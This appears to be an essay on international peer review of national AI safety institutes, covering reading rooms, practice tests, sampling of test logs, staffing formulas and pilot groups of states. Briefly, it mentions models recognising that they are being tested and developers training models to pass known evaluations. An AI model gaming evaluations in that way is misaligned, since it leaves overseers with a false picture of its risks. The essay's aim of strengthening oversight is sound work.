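Despite these rights, the state must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use national security as an excuse to hide a violation. If it shields something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

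Several of these measures would suit AI reviews. Assessors could pick test records at random, and the institute could hide the model's name and the details of the network. Assessors could also bring a program to run on the institute's computers, as the equivalent of the restricted chemical analysis. The program might report only whether the test scores matched the published conclusion. The institute would have to inspect it first to make sure it couldn't copy anything else.

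The most useful rule to copy is the one that requires a state under a challenge inspection to find another way to answer the inspectors' question when it refuses a request. An IPPAS host can simply decline to release a document. These are only the written rules, though, and a government might be much less cooperative when inspectors arrived at a real military site.

### Judging a cyber test without its results

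Suppose a state's institute has run 40 cyber evaluations in two years. It works much like Britain's AI Security Institute, which says its cyber team tests models on simulated networks and a large set of hacking puzzles. The hypothetical institute has told its government that no model can yet attack a well-defended network without human help. Its results are classified because some of its simulated networks copy real government ones.

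The assessors have to judge whether the institute tests competently. They don't know that in eight of the 40 evaluations, the simulated network kept crashing and the software recorded each crash as a failed attack, which made the models look less dangerous than they were.

**Redaction.** The institute hands over its 40 reports with the scores, network details and model names blacked out. The team could tell that the evaluations took place, how long they lasted and whether someone senior signed them off, but not whether the scores supported the conclusions. The institute also chooses what to black out, and might remove the paragraph in which a tester complained about the crashes. To discourage this, the team could ask to uncover a few passages at random, so that the institute would risk embarrassment if it had hidden something that didn't threaten security.

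In a **reading room**, the assessors read the test logs under supervision, with the scores covered. They can't bring phones or take copies, and an official checks their notes when they leave. A model evaluator could now find the crashes. If she picked five of the 40 logs at random, she would have a 69% chance of getting at least one of the eight flawed ones, or 92% if she picked ten. She would still have to recognise the flaw, and she couldn't run her own analysis or send a puzzling log to a colleague.

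If all ten logs were sound, the team could conclude that most of the institute's evaluations probably were too, but it couldn't rule out a few flawed ones. If four of the 40 were flawed, ten logs chosen at random would all be sound 30% of the time. The team also couldn't judge how dangerous the models were, because it hadn't seen the scores.

**A cleared sub-team.** Two assessors with clearances that the host recognises read everything, including the results, and give the rest of the team only their conclusion. They could judge whether the institute's advice to its government was right, which no other arrangement allows. But the other assessors would have to sign a finding they couldn't check, and the public would know even less. The host might also insist on editing the conclusion because it was based on classified material. The finding would be more convincing if the two had different employers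 and wrote separate opinions before comparing them.

A team limited to **questions on method** interviews the testers but sees no records. It could find out whether they understand their subject, for example by asking how they would notice that a model had recognised a test, but it couldn't conclude that they work as they describe. The crashes would come up only if an assessor happened to ask how the software records them and the tester knew the answer. A good question would be which of their own tests went wrong and how they found out. Testers who can describe several failures in detail probably look for them, and an institute that claims never to have had one should worry the team.

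The assessors could learn more by setting the institute a practice test, just as medical laboratories often prove their competence on samples whose contents the examiner already knows. They could give the institute an open-weight model and a small simulated network with a hidden fault, such as one that records crashes as failed attacks, and see whether its testers find the fault. Neither side would have to reveal a secret. The institute could start some weeks before the visit, because a proper test takes longer than the visit.

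Staff who know they are being watched will try harder than usual, so a practice test shows their best work rather than their usual work. Together with ten randomly chosen logs, the test would give the team fairly good evidence about the institute's competence. The team still couldn't conclude that the government knew how dangerous the latest models were, and should say so in its report.

### The case for refusing and the case against

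A state has good reasons to refuse access. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each had a 1% chance of losing or leaking a file, showing it to six assessors and three reviewers would create a risk of almost 9%. Assessors also take what they have read back to their own governments, some of which may be planning cyber attacks on the host. Even details of how an institute tests models can do harm, because a developer that knew exactly what the tests were could train its models to pass them.

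Refusing access may also protect the testing itself. Where developers share unreleased models voluntarily, they do so because they trust the institute to keep their secrets. If an institute showed the records to foreign officials, developers might stop sharing their models. A government could also point to international practice, since a draft IAEA guide (2025) cites two treaties that recognise the need to keep nuclear security information confidential.

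One argument against letting governments refuse to show assessors classified results is that a government with weak testing has the most to hide. If it can classify its results and still receive a good report, other governments with weak testing will do the same. Readers could not tell whether an institute was protecting a real secret or its reputation. The assessors would have to judge plans and interviews, which a well-prepared government can make look excellent.

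Assessors could solve part of this problem by treating missing evidence as a bad sign. Governments with good results would then want to show them, and those that still refused would look worse. But this works only when disclosure does little harm. Otherwise, a government with excellent testing and a legitimate reason for secrecy would get the same poor mark as one with no testing.

A review without access to secret information can therefore show whether an institute has the staff, methods and habits to test well, but it can't confirm that a particular result is right, and a team that rated this would be guessing. FATF's rule that the country must prove its case should apply in a milder form. Where a state withheld results, the assessors could mark that part "not demonstrated" rather than "ineffective", and list what they asked for and what the state offered instead. A state that refused to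 share results but gave access to randomly chosen logs and a practice test would then look much better than one that offered only a presentation.

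## Staffing a worldwide AI review: numbers and options

Reviewing all 193 UN member states once every six years would mean about 32 reviews a year. If each review needed six assessors and three outside reviewers, organisers would have to fill about 290 places a year. A complete FATF evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. If AI reviews took 18 months each, about 48 would be under way at any time.

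Six years is a long gap for a country whose companies build frontier models. If ten states had major developers and each state was reviewed every two years, those five reviews a year would need 30 assessors and 15 outside reviewers. With the other 183 states on the six-year cycle, the total would rise to about 320 places a year for assessors and outside reviewers.

Even on the simple six-year cycle, the average state would have to fill nine places per round, including six for assessors, one more than the minimum in FATF's early draft. If each assessor gave three months, as the IMF expects for financial reviews, 32 reviews a year would need the equivalent of only 48 full-time assessors. The world has enough lawyers and regulators for that, but it is much less clear that it has enough model evaluators.

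### How a pool of 500 shrinks to 30

The number of evaluators who could join a particular review is roughly

P(1 − s)(1 − c)k

Here *P* is the number of specialists in the world, *s* is the share who come from the assessed state, *c* is the share with a disqualifying conflict of interest, and *k* is the share the assessed state would clear to see its secret records.

In a review of the United States with *P* = 500, *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.3, half of the 500 drop out because they are American, which leaves 250. Conflicts of interest remove 60% of those, leaving 100, and the government would clear 30% of them, or 30 people. All four inputs are illustrative, since nobody has counted the world's evaluators.

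The formula gives thirty people for a team that needs one or two evaluators, but it doesn't account for whether they want to go, speak the right language or have employers who can spare them. If one in five were free in the right months, six would remain, and some of them might work for the same institute.

The formula also treats the three shares as independent, which they aren't. With the same inputs, the true answer could be anything from 0 to 150. It would be 150 if everyone the government would clear were also foreign and free of conflicts, and 0 if everyone without a conflict were American.

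Two of the links between the shares are easy to predict. Americans are more likely than foreigners to work for American developers, so many would fail both the nationality and conflict tests. If 200 of the 300 evaluators with conflicts were American, only 100 of the 250 foreigners would have one, leaving 150 people instead of 100. Clearance would remove more people than its overall share suggests, because a government clears its own citizens most easily and the nationality test has already excluded them. If Washington would clear only one in ten of the remaining foreigners, the 150 would shrink to 15. The organisers should therefore measure each share only among people who have passed the earlier tests.

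Clearance matters most in the original example because the smallest share of candidates passes it. Dropping the nationality rule would raise the result from 30 to 60, dropping the conflict rule would raise it to 75, and dropping the clearance requirement would raise it to 100. The organisers also have the most room to bargain over clearance, since an evaluator who reads randomly chosen test logs with the scores covered may not need one.

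Raising *P* helps only if the new people can pass the other tests. A hundred more evaluators at American developers would add nobody to a review of the United States. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions a proposal to expand the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to 100 full-time staff. A hundred new evaluators there might add about 30 reviewers, because they would come from outside the assessed state and have few commercial ties. By the same reasoning, if the training path described earlier produced 16 assessors a year from states without developers, it would add about five reviewers a year.

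### What the published proposals say about staff

Proposals for an international AI review tend to focus more on what to check than on who should check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is about treaty compliance, notes that researchers have yet to study many implementation questions in detail.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to a peer review, which is also one of the oldest. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. The organization would check whether a state had adopted the international standards and could enforce them, probably with something like FATF's test of effectiveness. Other states would refuse to import AI products from a state without a certificate.

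In one version of the plan, the governing body would elect the staff for limited terms, with quotas for each region. Regional quotas would help win over states without AI industries, but diplomats are poorly qualified to judge who can spot a weak cyber test. Trager and colleagues also describe a more practical arrangement, which the UN's aviation agency used to help Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. The agency's own staff worked alongside experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. They were helping to fix problems, but a review team could have the same mix of agency staff and national experts.

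The plan assumed that leading AI states would soon license developers and hold them liable for harm. In late 2026 the US federal government still relied largely on voluntary commitments, so such an organisation would have much less to certify.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would grow out of the AI safety institutes in five phases. The institutes would first test the new generation of models, then build systems for sharing data and testing together. Governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. The agency would mainly examine companies and their facilities, whereas Trager's organisation would examine states, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

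For staff, Belfield points to an agreement in which the British and American institutes said they would explore exchanging personnel. He also suggests a permanent secretariat for the summits, since each host government currently provides its own. He wrote the paper in September 2024, shortly before the institutes' network first met. In February 2026, NIST wrote that its testing centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. An agency that depended on closer cooperation between the institutes would now be harder to set up.

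The most prominent proposal of 2026 came from governments. The President of the Republic of Finland and Norway's prime minister jointly launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". It also calls for qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess risks, and for countries in every region to have expertise and trusted evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call has 22 endorsers, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The first three absences are serious for staffing because Britain has the largest known group of public evaluators and most of the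 leading developers are American or Chinese.

### Five places to find assessors

Borrowing officials from governments, as FATF does, would fill the most places at the lowest cost to the review body. Nearly every state has lawyers and regulators, and a government that sends assessors abroad will find it harder to dismiss a report on itself. Trager and colleagues take FATF as one of their models, although their proposed organisation would use its own staff to certify. FATF also accepts experts from its regional bodies and observer organisations, so an AI review could recruit beyond its own members.

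However, a duty to send people doesn't help if a government has no evaluator to send. The review body could limit the duty to lawyers and regulators, and spend the money from a FATF-style charge on evaluators. More governments may soon need their own evaluators. In 20 middle-sized AI powers, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 30 legal or policy provisions that give a national authority a duty to evaluate AI. Another 23 set up institutes, standards programmes and the like without imposing any duties, so the demand may be smaller than it looks.

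A permanent secretariat would be better at comparing countries, because the same people would visit many of them and no government could recall them. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026), Gabriel Accascina argues for such a body, modelled on the IAEA's standing presence in nuclear facilities. He observes that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, so two countries get a kind of safety assurance that the other 191 lack.

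On the estimate above, 48 full-time assessors could handle 32 reviews a year. CTED's experience suggests that more would be needed. It had 52 posts for about ten visits a year, and the same ratio would mean about 166 posts for 32 reviews. If a post cost $250,000, staffing would cost between $12 million and $42 million a year.

Permanent staff either lose touch with frontier models or learn too much about them. Trager and colleagues worry that international staff could pick up training methods and algorithms and pass them on. They would leave the supervision of companies to national regulators, so that few secrets reach the international body. They also describe how the IAEA restricts intelligence shared by governments to a few staff who sign non-disclosure agreements. These precautions protect secrets but deprive the staff of practice. A secretariat could keep its skills fresh by hiring evaluators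 for two or three years at a time, if it paid enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a body overseeing private auditors should pay more than governments do, and an international secretariat would need the same freedom.

A roster of individuals could include people who work for neither governments nor companies, especially academics. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends extra training for professors, postdocs and graduate students, who already have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income. The recommendation is about company audits, but the same people could serve on a peer review roster.

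Governments already nominate experts to international panels. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Those advisers only gave technical feedback on a text, which requires no site visits or clearance. The EU activated a 60-member scientific panel on general-purpose models in June 2026, according to *The US and EU Agree*, a page by LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI governance tools.

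If a review body needed ten evaluators a year, each person could serve once every two years, and half of those asked declined, the roster would need 40 names. An annual retainer and dates fixed well in advance would make people more likely to accept. Most professors would still have no security clearance, so the roster would be more useful for checking drafts from home than for reading test logs abroad.

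The number of private assessors could grow fastest, because their firms can charge for the work and pay salaries closer to what AI developers pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tiered accreditation, with special endorsements for fields such as cyber security and biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise the firms, and several governments could appoint and remove members of its board. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations in the United States, wants them to be able to work across borders (*What makes a country ready to govern AI?*). Draft laws in Nigeria and Kenya would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

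All of these plans are for assessing companies or their products. A firm that assessed a government might have clients among the developers that government supervises. It would also have a commercial reason to recommend that the government require more audits. A common fund would solve part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that chooses and pays the assessors, with a top company contributing roughly $10 million to $50 million. One such contribution might pay for a whole secretariat. But the firm would still want more audit work, so private assessors would be safer as technical contractors whose findings someone else turns into recommendations.

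Teams lent by AI safety institutes would have the most current skills, because their members have tested models recently. Some members also have clearances, and colleagues from the same institute need little time to learn to work together. Belfield's plan relies on the institutes for its technical work, and they have had some practice in cooperating through joint tests, such as the one described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

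States without AI industries could fairly object that the countries building AI would be approving one another's work. NIST's promise to advocate for American interests would hardly reassure them, and neither China nor India was a founding member of the network. To address this, the review body could take evaluators from at least two institutes for each review and give assessors from other states an equal say in the report. It could also invite evaluators from Chinese and Indian institutes, although this would make some hosts more reluctant to open their records.

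The ratings in the table are judgements based on these arguments and on how the existing bodies work.

| Source of assessors | Skill | Independence | Clearance | Acceptability to states without AI industries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials drafted from governments | Strong on law and supervision, weak on testing | Few ties to developers, strong ties to their own state | Possible between allies | High, because every state can take part | Low for the review body; governments pay the salaries |
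| Permanent secretariat | Good at comparing states; testing skill fades | High | Poor, because few states would trust its vetting | High if staff come from every region | $12m to $42m a year for 32 reviews |
| Roster of individuals | Varies widely | Good if members declare their interests | Poor for most academics | Fairly high if every region nominates people | Fees, retainers and travel |
| Accredited private assessors | Strong on testing, weak on government | Poor, unless a common fund pays them | Case by case | Low while most firms come from a few rich countries | Highest per day |
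| Teams lent by AI safety institutes | Strongest on testing | Depends on developers' goodwill and home governments | Best between allies | Low, unless others share control | Little money, but lost testing time at home |

No single source of reviewers does well in every column. A sensible mix would use officials for most of the work and borrow institute teams for the testing bodies. A small secretariat would keep the files and keep ratings consistent across similar countries, while people on a roster would check the drafts. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) similarly judged that no single institution or process could lead the related task of international scientific assessment of AI's risks.

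### Sending evaluators only where they are needed

Reviewers can do much of their work without visiting a country. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries using only public searches. On AI agents, for example, a country reaches the top tier only if it has rules for agents, limits on their permissions, human oversight and traceability, and its regulators have taken action. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official documents of seven countries and the European Union, assessing whether they cover serious risks and whether the responsible institutions can implement them.

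Lawyers could do this kind of work for all 193 states from their desks. They would notice if a law failed to cover models in testing, but not if an institute's software recorded crashes as failed attacks.

A review body could therefore split its teams by profession. Lawyers would first read the documents, and regulators would then visit to see how the authorities use their powers. Evaluators would visit only countries with a testing body, to examine its records and methods.

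If two evaluators spent four weeks every two years on each of the eleven jurisdictions with an institute, the work would come to 44 weeks a year, less than one full-time job. Having an evaluator spend three days checking each of the roughly 30 other reports produced in a year would add about 18 weeks. The review would still need many more than two people, because nobody could assess their own country and most employers would release someone for only a few weeks.

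If the team is split into regulators and evaluators, each group could write an accurate chapter but miss problems that appear only when their findings are combined. FATF avoids this risk by making every assessor contribute to the whole report. For example, a regulator might have approved three models on the strength of an institute's tests. The visiting regulators could find its decisions prompt and well documented, while the evaluators find that the tests were too weak to reveal much. Neither chapter would tell the reader that the three approvals had no sound basis.

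One person should therefore lead both halves of the team. The evaluators should read the chapter on the regulator before anyone settles the ratings, and then meet the rest of the team to discuss it. An extra week for each evaluator would add 11 weeks a year to the total above, which is little time to spend on catching such a mistake.

### Starting with a few states

A worldwide review would probably need the UN's support, and its members disagree about the UN's role in AI. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft resolution on AI governance. The United States and the European Union had both objected to the text. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the draft as affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. China has backed a separate World AI Cooperation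 Organization, whose founding agreement had 38 signatories by late November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. The General Assembly will discuss AI at an informal meeting on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027, as Biometric Update reports, but either seems unlikely to produce a review of 193 states.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could begin and admit others later. Six states with institutes could each be reviewed by the others once every two years. That would mean three reviews a year, with 27 places to fill. Six of those places would be for evaluators if each team had two. Each state would lend one evaluator a year, which even a small institute might manage.

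After two years of a pilot, the organisers would also know how many evaluators had declined, how many had conflicts and how many the hosts had refused to clear. They could then replace the guesses for *s*, *c* and *k* with values calculated for six countries, and would have a much better idea of whether reviewing 30 states was feasible.

The 22 endorsers of the Finnish and Norwegian call are one possible source of members. They include leaders from at least five of the ten founding members of the institutes' network (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore). The endorsers could practise by reviewing one another's regimes, but without the United States or China they would see little of how a state supervises the largest frontier developers.

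Trade restrictions could put pressure on the absent states. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market, and says 18 heads of state and government have signed it, according to dpa-AFX. This resembles the import rule that Trager and colleagues proposed. But states that depend on American models would hurt themselves by shutting those models out, so the threat might not be credible until a large market such as the EU made it.

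A small group also has a legitimacy problem, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge. The founders would write rules that suited them, and countries that joined later would have to accept them. To make this less likely, the founders could reserve two of the six assessor places on every team for people from states without AI industries. Three reviews a year would then give six such people experience assessing a country, and some of them could lead teams by the time their own governments joined. The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence for AI capacity-building, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These centres could help find and prepare candidates.

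The first reviews could also cover less ground. Belfield notes that the IAEA's earliest safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency later grew to include more than 90% of UN members. For AI, the containment of models during testing would be a good starting point. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A pilot on containment would need evaluators with cyber skills but no biosecurity specialists. Its assessors could ask each government how it makes sure that a model under test can't reach the internet.
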